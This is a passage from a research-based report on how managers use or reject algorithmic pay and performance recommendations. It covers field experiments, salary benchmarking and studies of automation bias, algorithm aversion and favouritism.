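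However, moving money between teams can't change how a manager divides it within a team, and the displayed guidance seems to have affected that division. In the control group, women's average salary after the review was 6.86% below men's on the same team, including differences between jobs. The gap was 0.54 percentage points smaller when managers were shown a range, 0.65 smaller when they were shown a value, and 0.38 smaller when only the budget was moved. The evidence for an effect is weak in the two guidance groups, and the Budget group's result could easily be chance.

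In a more informative comparison in the paper's appendix, Alfitian and colleagues divided teams into thirds by how much the formula changed each team's budget. The table shows women's salaries after the review relative to those of men with the same job and previous salary.

| Group | Budget cut by more than 3.6% | Budget changed by less than 5% | Budget raised by more than 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
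| Control (change not applied) | −0.65% | −0.79% | −0.70% |
| Budget | −0.63% | −0.31% | −0.01% |
| Guidance Range | −0.33% | −0.15% | −0.04% |
| Guidance Value | +0.22% | +0.17% | −0.17% |

Where the budget grew, women gained about as much whether or not managers saw a figure for each person. Where it shrank, the gap closed only when managers saw those figures. Managers who didn't see them seem to have shared out the cut in a way that left women as far behind as before, while those who did took more of it from people high in the band.

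The subgroups are small, with about 24 control managers in each third, and only the Guidance Value results in the first two columns differ clearly from the control group. Those results are still the study's best evidence that a number on a screen changed what managers did, because extra money cannot explain them.

The *Journal of Labor Economics* has since accepted a revised version of the paper, in which the researchers put more weight on managers' behaviour. They now conclude that the gap closed by much more than the new budgets alone could explain. If so, managers in the Budget group must also have divided their money differently, without any individual figures to guide them. The firm had told all three groups that the scheme was meant to promote pay equity, and some managers may have acted on that message. The message could also explain part of the change in the guidance groups.

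### Managers followed the figure loosely

Managers in the Guidance Value group entered the displayed figure, to one decimal place, for about 9% of employees. Managers in the Budget and Guidance Range groups could not see the exact figure, but matched it by coincidence for about 4% and 3% of employees respectively. In the earlier version of the study, which had a slightly smaller sample, the rate of coincidental matches in the control group was 2.3%. Displaying the figure therefore led to roughly five to seven more exact matches per hundred employees.

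The low match rate does not necessarily conflict with the result at IBM, where fewer than 5% of managers reportedly disagreed with the recommendations. An exact match is a very strict test of agreement, and IBM's measure was probably much looser. Suppose a manager has 3% in mind, sees 1.8% and enters 2.0%. The match rate counts this as a departure from the guidance, although the manager has moved 83% of the way to it. Alfitian and colleagues could not calculate a weight of advice because they had no record of what managers would have entered without the guidance.

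The screens may also have made it easy to depart from the figure. It appeared beside a box where managers typed the raise, so entering 2.0% took no more effort than entering 1.8%. Managers did not have to write a justification, though IBM's staff reportedly do. The instructions also gave managers a reason to depart from the guidance, by stating that it left out performance.

Managers seem to have taken performance into account. In the control group, employees whom a panel of managers had classed as talents, about 11% of the total, ended up with salaries about 1% higher than those of comparable colleagues. This premium did not shrink in any of the other groups, and it grew in the Budget group. People who had met more of their bonus targets also still received larger raises. The share of consultants' time that the firm could bill to clients was unrelated to raises in the control group, so there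 was little connection for the guidance to weaken. However, the score for bonus targets usually comes from the managers' own assessments, so these checks show that managers kept rewarding the people they rated highly, but not whether the ratings were fair.

In a survey that 41% of managers answered, the Budget group was less satisfied with the process than the control group by nearly one standard deviation, a large difference. The gap was largest, at about 1.5 standard deviations, among managers who had not gained money. The two groups with guidance were also less satisfied than the control group, but by less, and those differences could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that a smaller budget seemed arbitrary to managers who could not see the individual figures behind it.

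Managers in the Guidance Value group also felt no less accountable for their decisions than managers in the control group. Their employees were slightly more likely to report that the manager had blamed the raise on circumstances beyond the manager's control, though the evidence for this is weak. If the difference is real, it would be odd, because it would mean that managers considered the decision their own but told employees otherwise.

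Copying the formula's figure for everyone would have gone against the firm's instructions, because it is the same for a strong performer and a weak one who earn the same salary in the same job. The formula also budgets a large raise for anyone low in the band, even someone who is there for a good reason, such as a recent promotion. But the managers knew what the formula left out, and most of them adjusted for something. The experiment shows that a figure can influence managers who rarely copy it. It does not show automation bias, because nobody established that the raises they gave under its influence were worse than the ones they would have chosen alone.

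### A number already in the box

Hired.com, a recruitment site mostly for software engineers, put the figure in the salary box itself. Candidates state the salary they want, and employers see this request beside the candidate's résumé before they bid. *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) covers more than 110,000 candidates and 460,000 bids. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, a difference of about $3,830 a year. Employers bid 2.2% less for them, and final offers to those who got the job were 1.4% lower.

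Employers' bids stayed close to what candidates asked for. The résumé accounts for 82% of the variation in bids, and adding the request raises this to 95%. Employers bid the same for women and men who asked for the same amount. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the request moved the bid, because a request might reflect something the résumé leaves out, such as a strong offer from another firm.

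A change to the site in the middle of 2018 provides better evidence. Until then, every candidate had typed a request into an empty box. The site then began pre-filling the box for software engineers in San Francisco with the median bid from the past 12 months for people with the same job title, experience and preferred location. Candidates could change the number. After this change, the gender gaps in requests, bids and final offers all fell to zero, mainly because women asked for more. Employers did not bid for women less often as a result, and women were no less likely to receive a final offer.

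Roussille compared outcomes before and after the change, without random assignment, so something else that happened in San Francisco at the same time could in principle explain the result. But it is hard to imagine what else would have led women to raise their requests far more than men at the moment the box changed.

The pre-filled number may have informed candidates about what employers were paying, or it may have anchored them. Roussille finds the evidence most consistent with information, meaning that women had underestimated the market rate for people like themselves and seeing the median corrected their estimates. The widest gaps in requests fit this reading to some extent, since they appeared among people who were out of work, had more experience and had fewer credentials, some of whom may have had little idea of current pay. But the site never filled the box with a number that was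 too high or too low, so it is difficult to say how many candidates learned from the median and how many just left it there.

A typical candidate made no mistake by accepting the figure. It was a market median, computed from real bids for similar people. Because men made up about four-fifths of the site's candidates, it mostly reflected what employers bid for men. The median didn't account for what sets a candidate apart from others with the same title and years of experience, so an engineer with rare skills who accepted it may have asked for too little.

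The figure shown to candidates also changed the bids of employers, who saw a candidate's request but no pre-filled figure of their own. An employer that wants to know whether a tool is shaping its salary offers would have to look at what the form shows candidates as well as what it shows managers.

### Employers who look up the market rate

Many employers look up a figure themselves. In salary benchmarking, an employer checks what other firms pay for a job before deciding what to offer. A survey in *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) found that 87.6% of HR professionals who help set salaries use such benchmarks. Most of them consult more than one source, and only 36.6% use benchmarks for every new hire. Some said they look up a job when they have little experience of hiring for it, which is when outside information is most useful.

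Cullen and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) studied what happened when the largest payroll company in the United States gave its clients an online benchmark tool. A user types in a job title and sees statistics from the company's payroll records, with the median base salary displayed most prominently. They followed 586 firms that gained access and 1,419 similar firms that did not.

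For the jobs that firms looked up with the tool, the starting salaries they set differed from the median by an average of 19.8% before they had the tool and 14.9% afterwards. Firms that had paid above the median offered less, and those that had paid below it offered more. Average pay across all jobs barely changed.

The payroll company's sales staff offered the tool to clients in a more or less arbitrary order, often during calls about something else. For jobs that firms looked up, salaries moved towards the median in the quarter after the firms gained access, with no trend beforehand. The researchers found no such shift for jobs that the same firms never looked up, or at firms without the tool. This is good evidence that the figure caused the change, though weaker than random assignment would have provided.

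If every employer had moved the same fraction of the way to the median, the fall of a quarter would correspond to a weight of advice of about 0.25, close to the average of 0.30 in the advice research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. This comparison is rough, because many of these firms had already consulted other benchmarks and their earlier salaries were not uninformed first guesses.

The effect was stronger for jobs that require less skill, such as bank teller or receptionist. The average distance from the median fell by 40% for these jobs, from 14.5% to 8.7%, and by about 15% for more skilled jobs such as software developer, from 24.0% to 20.5%. Cullen and colleagues suggest that employers see candidates for less skilled jobs as interchangeable and want to pay them all the going rate, while for skilled jobs they also consider each candidate's expectations and other offers. On this explanation,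 employers gave the figure less weight when they had more information of their own, which is consistent with the formula for weighing two sources by their reliability.

Pay for the less skilled jobs also rose, by 5% to 7% depending on the comparison group. New hires in those jobs became nearly 7 percentage points more likely to stay at least a year, although this is statistically reliable with only one of the two comparison groups. Some of these employers had probably been underpaying without knowing it and found that higher pay kept people longer.

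An employer could have good business reasons to follow the median. The researchers describe a market in which firms don't know what their competitors are offering, so they may pay more than they need to or offer too little to fill the job. A firm that learns the going rate should cut offers that are too high and raise those that are too low. The firms in the study did this, which is consistent with sensible use of accurate information. Applicants whose offers would otherwise have been above the median still ended up with lower salaries.

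The figures were also about as good as benchmarks get, because they came from actual payroll records. Their weak point is the matching of job titles. Firms use different titles for the same job, such as "inventory handler" and "material handler", so the payroll company used machine learning to match its clients' titles to about 2,200 standard ones. If the match is poor, an employer will see an accurate median for the wrong job. Following it without noticing would be a commission error, but the researchers did not look for such cases. They left the weakest fifth of the matches out of their main analysis and got similar results when they included them.

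### A wage suggestion learned from old job postings

*Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions* (Chiplunkar, 2025) describes a trial that could have shown whether employers go along with unfairness that a model has learned from past pay. The trial ran on a job platform where employers can request only women or only men. When an employer writes a posting, the platform suggests a wage range from a model trained on earlier postings with similar requirements. The requested gender is one of the model's inputs, so if employers have offered less in postings for women, the model may suggest less for the next such posting.

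The trial used only postings for women, with a planned sample of 14,199. A computer assigned each posting to one of three groups. Some employers saw the standard suggestion. Others saw one described in the registration as gender-blind, which in practice was the range the model would suggest for a posting aimed at men. The rest saw no suggestion. The researchers planned to compare the posted wages, the listed requirements, and the number and qualifications of applicants.

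Comparing the standard and gender-blind groups would have shown how much of a difference in the suggested wage carries over to the posted wage. The group without a suggestion would have shown whether employers offer women just as little on their own.

The trial also came closer than the other three studies to testing how people respond to a demonstrably wrong figure, because the model could suggest different wages for women and men in the same job. However, each employer saw at most one of the two suggestions, so posting the lower wage would show that the model's bias had reached real pay, but not that the employer had been careless.

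The pilot ran from 24 February to 31 March 2022. The platform then changed its priorities and broke off contact with the researchers before the full trial could begin. They registered the study in July 2025, more than three years after collecting the data, and the registry lists no results or paper.

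## When do managers follow a recommended figure, and when do they reject it?

Managers usually move partway toward a recommended figure once they see it. But many people reject an algorithm when they can't adjust its output, especially after seeing it make mistakes. Managers are also more likely to use a figure that favors the employee. In an experiment with 242 managers, about 60% used an algorithm's rating of an employee when it was high, compared with about 42% when it was low.

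### From aversion to appreciation

Statistical formulas predict many outcomes, including employee performance, better than people do. Researchers have known this for decades, but professionals have often ignored the formulas. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, investigated why. Participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own earnings would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a person's.

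Most people who had seen no results chose the model over the human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence faster when the model made a mistake than when the human made the same one.

These participants did not necessarily think badly of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people credit algorithms with weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious errors, and humans with learning from experience and spotting exceptions. A manager who believes this could agree that a pay formula is right on average and still reject its figure for any team member who seems unusual.

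Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported a seemingly opposite result. Across a variety of estimates and forecasts, people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible because the people who rejected the algorithm in the 2015 experiments had seen it err and had to choose one forecaster or the other, while those who favored the algorithm in the 2019 study had seen no errors and were adjusting their own estimates.

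Later researchers have tried to predict which reaction will occur. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans, by 0.27 standard deviations on average, when they thought that AI was more capable and that the decision didn't need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations.

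Pay decisions probably combine a task that seems suited to a computer, such as estimating what accountants in Denver earn, with one that doesn't, such as judging what one accountant deserves after a difficult year. If Qin and colleagues are right, managers should accept the market component of a recommended raise more readily than the performance component. A tool that combines the two into one percentage makes it harder for managers to treat them differently.

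A manager can prefer human advice to AI advice and still show automation bias. For example, a manager may know an employee's work far better than the tool does, so that the tool's figure deserves a weight of only 0.2. If the manager gives it 0.4 but would have given 0.6 to the same figure from a colleague, the manager shows algorithm aversion by trusting the tool less than a colleague, but also automation bias by giving the figure more weight than it deserves. The employee's raise then ends up too close to the tool's figure.

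### Refusing the tool and following its number

Dietvorst and colleagues later showed that whether people follow a recommended figure depends heavily on how the decision is set up. For the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked 288 people (average age 22) to estimate how 20 real high-school seniors had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model used the same nine facts and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

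One group had to choose between relying on the model completely and not using it at all, and only 32% chose the model. In a second group, anyone who chose the model could change each of its estimates by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of its 20 estimates, and 73% chose it. Many made fewer or smaller changes than they were allowed. Those who could change each estimate by up to 10 percentiles changed it by 4.7 on average.

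A fourth group did not have to choose. They saw the model's estimate beside each student's record and could use it as they liked, much like a manager whose review form already shows a figure. Their answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see the model's estimates. Seeing the estimate therefore reduced the average distance by about 56%. If everyone had moved the same share of the way toward the model's estimate, the weight of advice would be 0.56.

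Two-thirds of people in one group refused to rely on the model, while people in another group, randomly drawn from the same pool, moved their estimates more than halfway toward its figures. The shift helped them, since every group that could combine the model's figures with its own judgment forecast more accurately than the group that had to choose between the two.

In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were about as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts only slightly as when they could change them more. Being able to change the forecasts also made people more satisfied with the process and kept them from losing confidence after the model made errors. An employer may therefore win managers' acceptance by letting them adjust each raise by even half a point. That is useful if the figures are good, but it could also make managers more tolerant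 of a tool that is often wrong.

People's decisions about whether to use an algorithm also reflect what they think of their own judgment. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, had 754 online participants play managers who chose between pairs of workers. The managers earned £2 if the worker they hired did better than the other on a short test. An algorithm picked the better worker 67% of the time and the managers 56%, but only 34% of managers delegated their decisions to it. When the researchers told managers how well they had done, the share rose to 50%. The increase came mainly from managers who stood to gain by delegating. Explaining how the algorithm worked made no detectable difference.

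Employers can't give managers this kind of feedback on raises because there is no correct figure to compare them with. An overconfident manager may eventually see a recruit fail, but may never see comparable evidence that a raise was wrong.

Experiments in which people accept or refuse an algorithm outright are most relevant to managers deciding whether to consult a chatbot, or employers deciding whether to buy a tool. They are less useful for predicting how managers respond to a figure already on the form. People may also show clearer preferences between sources when asked to choose. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) notes that people who choose a source, or rate its likely accuracy, tend to prefer algorithms for objective tasks and humans for subjective ones. They often like a combination of the two best, and a recommended figure that a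 manager can edit is close to such a combination.

### Why one manager can make both mistakes

People who adjust a recommended figure can still give it the wrong weight. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, says that, as a result, people rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is valuable and too little when it isn't.

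In a pay review, a manager might work beside Ana every day and know about a project that the tool's figure doesn't reflect. If the manager's figure for her is typically off by 1 point and the tool's by 2, the formula for weighing two sources gives the tool a weight of 0.2. Ben joined last month and works in another city. If the manager's figure for him is typically off by 2 points and the tool's by 1, the tool's weight should be 0.8. A manager who gives the tool a weight of 0.5 in both cases relies on it too much for Ana, which is automation bias, and too little for Ben, which is algorithm aversion.

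The manager's average weight is 0.5, which is also the average of the two correct weights. An employer that looked only at this average would conclude its managers were using the tool well. To find the problem, it would have to compare cases where managers have extra information with cases where they don't.

### Good news and bad news

Under the constant-weight explanation, managers want to be accurate but misjudge how much to rely on the tool. They may also reject a figure because they dislike it. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested this possibility in *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, an experiment published in *The Accounting Review* and described in UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee and gave them an algorithm's rating of the employee's customer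 relationships, which they could use or set aside in favor of their own judgment.

The researchers randomly varied the algorithm's recommendation and what managers could change. The recommended rating was either high or low, which an earlier version of the study, *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, describes as above or below average. Some managers could change nothing, some could adjust the final rating, and some could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

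| What the managers saw and could do | Share who used the algorithm |
|---|---|
| High rating | About 60% |
| Low rating, no right to adjust | About 42% |
| Low rating, could adjust the final rating | No improvement |
| Low rating, could adjust the calculation | 63% |

If the six groups were the same size, each had about 40 managers. Any one of these percentages could then be off by about 15 points, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

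Managers who were reluctant to use the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not to think the algorithm was technically flawed. Some extra doubt about a low rating could still be reasonable. UNSW Business School cites research in which 60–70% of employees typically receive one of the top two ratings. If most employees really do perform well, a low score is unusual and so more likely to be a mistake. But lenient managers helped produce those high ratings, so the ratings are weak grounds for doubting a low score.

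Letting managers adjust the final rating was ineffective, which seems to contradict the experiment on test scores, where a similar right more than doubled the use of the model. The reason may be that people wanted different things. Someone who fears that a forecast is wrong can feel better after correcting it a little, but a manager who dreads telling an employee about a poor rating gains little by raising it slightly, because it is still poor. Lin and colleagues also stress that changing the rating does not explain how the algorithm arrived at it.

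Managers who could adjust the calculation felt they understood the algorithm better, and this feeling was linked to greater use. Neither the time they spent experimenting with it nor a general sense of autonomy explained the increase. Telling people how the hiring algorithm worked had not made them more willing to delegate, so being able to change the calculation and see the result may matter more than being told how it works. The results may also differ because managers need an explanation they can give the employee, and participants in the hiring experiment did not.

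However, higher use does not necessarily mean better ratings, because a manager who can change the weights can choose ones that favour the employee. The rating would then count as the algorithm's but reflect the manager's wishes. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, describe a related risk, customisation bias, in which people who have adjusted a system trust it too much because they mistake its output for their own knowledge.

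### How selective adherence brings favouritism back

Each manager in Lin and colleagues' experiment rated one invented employee, so the direct finding is leniency, or rating people higher than they deserve. Leniency becomes favouritism if managers protect some relationships more than others. That step is an inference, but a modest one, because the researchers identified concern for the relationship as the motive.

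For example, three employees might share a bonus pool of $16,000 in proportion to their ratings. The tool gives Priya a 4 and Tom and Lucy a 2 each, so Priya would receive $8,000 and the other two $4,000 each. The manager, who often has lunch with Tom, raises his rating to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. Priya and Tom now get $6,400 each and Lucy gets $3,200. Tom has gained $2,400, with $1,600 coming from Priya's share and $800 from Lucy's.

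The manager has accepted two of the three recommendations, and each looks defensible by itself. If Lucy complains, the manager can say that her rating came from the algorithm. Without the tool, the manager would have to justify giving her half of Tom's rating. The tool may therefore make the unequal treatment easier to defend, even if its original ratings were fair.

This matters for how an employer reads its override rate. If managers reject a tenth of all recommendations and most of those are low figures for people they like, the tool will look widely accepted while having little effect on the favouritism it was meant to reduce. Humphreys advises employers to look for patterns in which figures managers override, rather than assuming that a tool in use is having an effect. (Managers may also favour people of a particular gender or nationality in this way.)

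### Would managers rather let a machine deliver bad news?

A manager who fears an awkward conversation could instead let the algorithm decide. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this idea, known as blame avoidance, in an online experiment in Germany. The 288 participants, who were graduate students and young professionals, imagined being the chief information officer of a large company. They predicted how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants, on a scale from 1 to 100. Half the scenarios led to promotions for people above an unknown threshold, and the other half to dismissals for people below one.

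Participants chose whether to use their own forecasts or an algorithm's before making the predictions that counted. Some first completed ten practice rounds, where they saw each employee's true score and the algorithm's prediction. The researchers designed the task so that the algorithm and the participants would be about equally accurate, and both missed by about 20 points on average. Accurate predictions improved participants' chances of winning a gift voucher.

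| Decision | Delegated without practice rounds | Delegated after practice rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | 22 of 77 (29%) | 6 of 59 (10%) |
| Dismissals | 25 of 81 (31%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

Overall, 23% of people delegated the decision to the algorithm. They delegated dismissals slightly more often than promotions (25% versus 21%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm perform had a clearer effect, reducing delegation from 30% to 15%. This repeats the central finding of the 2015 experiments in a setting closer to personnel work.

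The experiment gives little support to blame avoidance as an explanation but does not rule it out. The odds of delegating a dismissal were 1.28 times those of delegating a promotion, but the margin of error, from 0.71 to 2.34, allows for a substantial effect in either direction. Participants also had little blame to avoid, because they had no real employee to face and no colleague who might blame them. The algorithm was no better than they were, so those who kept the decision gave up almost nothing.

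Maasland and Weißmüller also found that participants who delegated had more confidence in the algorithm and less in human forecasts. Participants reported this confidence after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice.

Their participants chose before they knew what the algorithm would recommend, whereas Lin and colleagues' managers had already seen the rating. A manager might like letting software distribute small raises, then object when it proposes 1% for a valued colleague. Managers of real teams also have to announce the result whoever produced it, so delegating the decision does less to help them avoid blame.

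The effect of practice rounds is harder to apply to pay, because managers can't see whether a recommended raise was wrong. They can see that a figure differs from their own or upsets an employee, and they may treat either as an error. A manager with poor judgment could lose confidence in a good tool this way, while another could keep trusting a bad one because its figures always look plausible.

Even publishing an algorithm's accuracy rate might not make managers much more likely to follow its figure. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found that telling people an adviser was highly but not perfectly accurate increased reliance on human advisers more than on algorithms, particularly for financial reporting decisions as opposed to decisions about running the business. They expected this because people penalise algorithms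 more than humans for errors.

### How managers divide bonuses without an algorithm

A manager who rejects a recommended figure relies on their own judgment, which has its own biases. Many bonus plans specify some performance measures in advance, such as sales, and let the manager consider other information, such as help given to colleagues. *Dividing the Pie* describes an experiment on whether managers give this other information full weight when they divide a bonus pool. Many participants started from an anchor and adjusted too little.

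Some managers started from an anchor, which depended on whether the plan gave them discretion over the whole pool or only part of it, and they adjusted too little from it in both cases. Others tried to calculate the shares comprehensively, but of these, only managers with discretion over the whole pool took full account of the additional information.

An employee whose best work falls outside the formal measures can therefore lose money even when the manager uses no software. Suppose a plan measures only sales, and two salespeople sell the same amount, but one also trained three new colleagues. A manager who starts from equal sales figures may add too little for the training. A tool that recommends equal bonuses would give the manager the same starting point, so to attribute the result to automation bias, a researcher would need to show that the manager would have added more for the training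 without the tool.

Managers can also anchor on facts that should hardly matter, such as team size. In *A novel bias in managers' allocation of bonuses to teams* (2023), participants acting as managers gave more money to the larger of two teams, although the teams had produced almost the same amount of work. Managers who supervise real teams showed the same bias. Most participants endorsed the rule of rewarding contribution. Under that rule, a team of four and a team of six that contribute equally should each get $25,000 of a $50,000 pool, whereas dividing the money by headcount would give them $20,000 and $30,000. Drawing attention to each team's contribution reduced the bias.

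A tool that calculated shares from contribution could correct that mistake, provided managers didn't override it because the smaller team's share looked too large. It could also correct some leniency. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) note in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* that human ratings tend to cluster near the middle of the scale and are often too generous. When they gave language models noisy but objective information about performance, the models rated people substantially more accurately than human raters did. Rilke and Sliwka attribute this partly to the models making fewer mistakes in processing the information and partly to concern for the employee influencing them less.

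Managers are most likely to undo that second advantage. A model unaffected by concern for the employee will give some low ratings that a manager would have avoided, and the managers in Lin and colleagues' study were least willing to use ratings like these. Managers may therefore reject the tool for the same quality that makes it better than human judgment.

### Does expertise protect managers?

People who know a task well seem less likely to follow a computer's advice blindly. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed studies of AI systems that help people analyse data and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts but gave them unfamiliar tasks. Three tested experts on tasks from their own work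 and found much weaker evidence of the bias. These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the review's count is off by one. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on familiar tasks.

This is a useful warning against applying results from online workers, including Rastogi and colleagues' participants, to managers. But the review counts studies without weighing their size or measuring the difference in bias. Expertise, familiarity and motivation also tend to occur together, so it is unclear which one protects people from the bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of it comes from participants who have no incentive to review the recommendations properly. Expertise and familiarity don't protect people completely, since the pathologists described earlier were experts on a familiar task and wrong predictions still changed some of their answers.

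Managers may make pay decisions only once a year, and many know little about market rates in other cities or the cost of replacing someone with a rare skill. But they know what their employees have done, so they should be better at catching a figure that overlooks a person's work than one based on the wrong job title. The field evidence loosely fits this. Managers at the technology firm kept rewarding the people they rated highly, and employers followed market medians most closely where they probably had less information of their own.

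Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI as the number of variables grows, and that researchers have treated tasks with 12 variables as highly complex. IBM's tool reviews dozens of data points. People also rely on AI more in middling cases than in extreme ones, where the answer seems obvious. If managers behave the same way, they will decide for themselves about top performers and those who are clearly failing, and the tool will most influence decisions about employees in between.

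Managers may be more likely to reject a recommended figure when the stakes are high. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) summarises research in which people were more reluctant to use algorithms for subjective or emotional tasks and for advice that affected high-risk decisions. Pay decisions can be both subjective and emotional, but the employee has more at stake than the manager. An extra $2,000 may matter a great deal to the employee, while the manager is spending the company's money. A manager who expects an argument about a low raise has a reason to examine the figure closely, so errors are more likely to go through in the raises of employees who never complain.

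## Why is a system's figure hard to reject?

A manager may approve a recommended figure because it seems objective or expert, because the employer backs it, or because overriding it would take time, lose them money or damage their reputation. The first two reasons make the figure seem to deserve obedience, while the third can lead a manager to approve a figure they think is wrong. Researchers have studied all three influences but do not seem to have compared them in a pay review. Some also inferred the system's authority from people's behaviour instead of varying that authority.

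### Belief in the machine

The cleanest way to test the effect of belief is to give people the same advice under different labels. Logg, Minson and Moore did this in the experiments described earlier, and people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Other researchers have measured people's beliefs about AI and how well those people catch its mistakes.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant marked the suggested figure for each of ten tables as right or wrong. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their suggested figures were wrong.

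About a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. This fits the idea that trusting AI makes people less careful. But the researchers did not try to change anyone's attitude, and no group checked figures that supposedly came from a person. Some participants may be trusting in general, which would lead them both to think well of AI and to accept any figure they are shown.

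The high error rate also favoured suspicious participants. Someone who rejected all seven figures without reading the tables would have been right 57% of the time, not far below the average of 66–68%. Participants who disliked AI also rejected more correct figures. If a pay tool were wrong about only one employee in twenty, rejecting correct figures could make a sceptical manager less accurate than a trusting one.

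Early errors did not make Beck and colleagues' participants more cautious. Half saw three wrong figures first and the rest saw three correct ones, but both groups treated the later figures alike. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, but their participants could compare its forecasts with the true results. Beck and colleagues' participants seem to have had to notice the errors themselves, as managers do. These participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count.

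Pay decisions have no correct answer to check against, so a system's reputation for accurate calculation might matter less there. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied moral dilemmas, which also have no such answer. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone, and another answered on a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers. Two more groups heard a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. The voice gave one group only its answer and gave the other a sentence or two of justification as well. On 12 of the dilemmas, the voice or the six people gave answers that went against common moral norms.

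The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from "predicted" answers, which they derived from the group that answered alone, and interpreted a lower score as more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The AI that gave reasons therefore swayed people about as much as the unanimous group did, while the AI that only gave its answer swayed them clearly less.

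This experiment did vary the source of the advice, but it only weakly supports the idea that people obey a machine because it is a machine. No participant heard the same reasons from an individual person, so they may have found the arguments convincing whoever made them. For pay, the result raises a concern about tools that explain each recommendation, as Syndio's does, because a plausible explanation could make a poor figure harder to reject.

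Trusting a system can also lead people to put in less effort without making them follow its advice. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that the better an AI seems, the more reason recruiters have to stop thinking for themselves. In an online fact-checking experiment described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. A manager who behaved this way would skip the employee's file because the tool showed high confidence, then adjust its figure on a hunch.

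### The employer's backing

A figure on the official review form comes with the employer's approval, which a figure from a general chatbot lacks. The closest thing to a test of this approval's effect is an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group, published in July 2026. Some companies now give their AI systems names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, HR and finance managers in the experiment reviewed an AI's work less carefully once they thought of it as a coworker rather than software.

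Putting a system on the organisation chart is a form of endorsement, because only an employer can do it. But a job title may also make the system seem more capable or more human, in which case the managers relaxed because of what they believed about the system itself. A better test would keep the system's description the same and vary only whether senior management had approved it.

Endorsement can also help people use a good tool. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, points to a study of child protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult an AI tool in team meetings, and they received training on the information they had that the tool lacked. Their decisions improved, and Almog suspects that the encouragement reduced the stigma of using the tool. The technology firm's message to managers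 about pay equity may also have worked as an endorsement.

Many employers also claim that their pay system rewards merit. Castilla and Benard (2010), in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, tested how this claim affects bonuses in three experiments, none of which involved an algorithm. They recruited 445 people at a business school and describe them as having managerial experience, although only about 80% of those in the first experiment had worked as managers.

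Participants played managers at an invented company and divided $1,000 among three employees. A man and a woman had the same performance score and similar written reviews, which the researchers randomly swapped between them. The third employee had a lower score. Before seeing the employees, some participants read a list of company values that promised fair rewards based on performance, and ticked the ones they agreed with. The others did the same with a list that made no such promise.

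| Experiment | Bonuses when the company claimed to pay on merit | Bonuses when it made no such claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (229 people) | Man $419, woman $372 | Man $368, woman $420 |
| 2 (115 people) | Man $412, woman $378 | Man $364, woman $411 |
| 3 (101 people) | Man $420, woman $374 | Man $400, woman $402 |

The man received $34 to $46 more than the woman whenever the company claimed to pay on merit. In the first two experiments, the other list stressed that managers could use their discretion, and participants who read it favoured the woman. Castilla and Benard suspected that this had made them worry about biased reviews and try to compensate. They wrote a more neutral list for the third experiment, and the woman's advantage disappeared.

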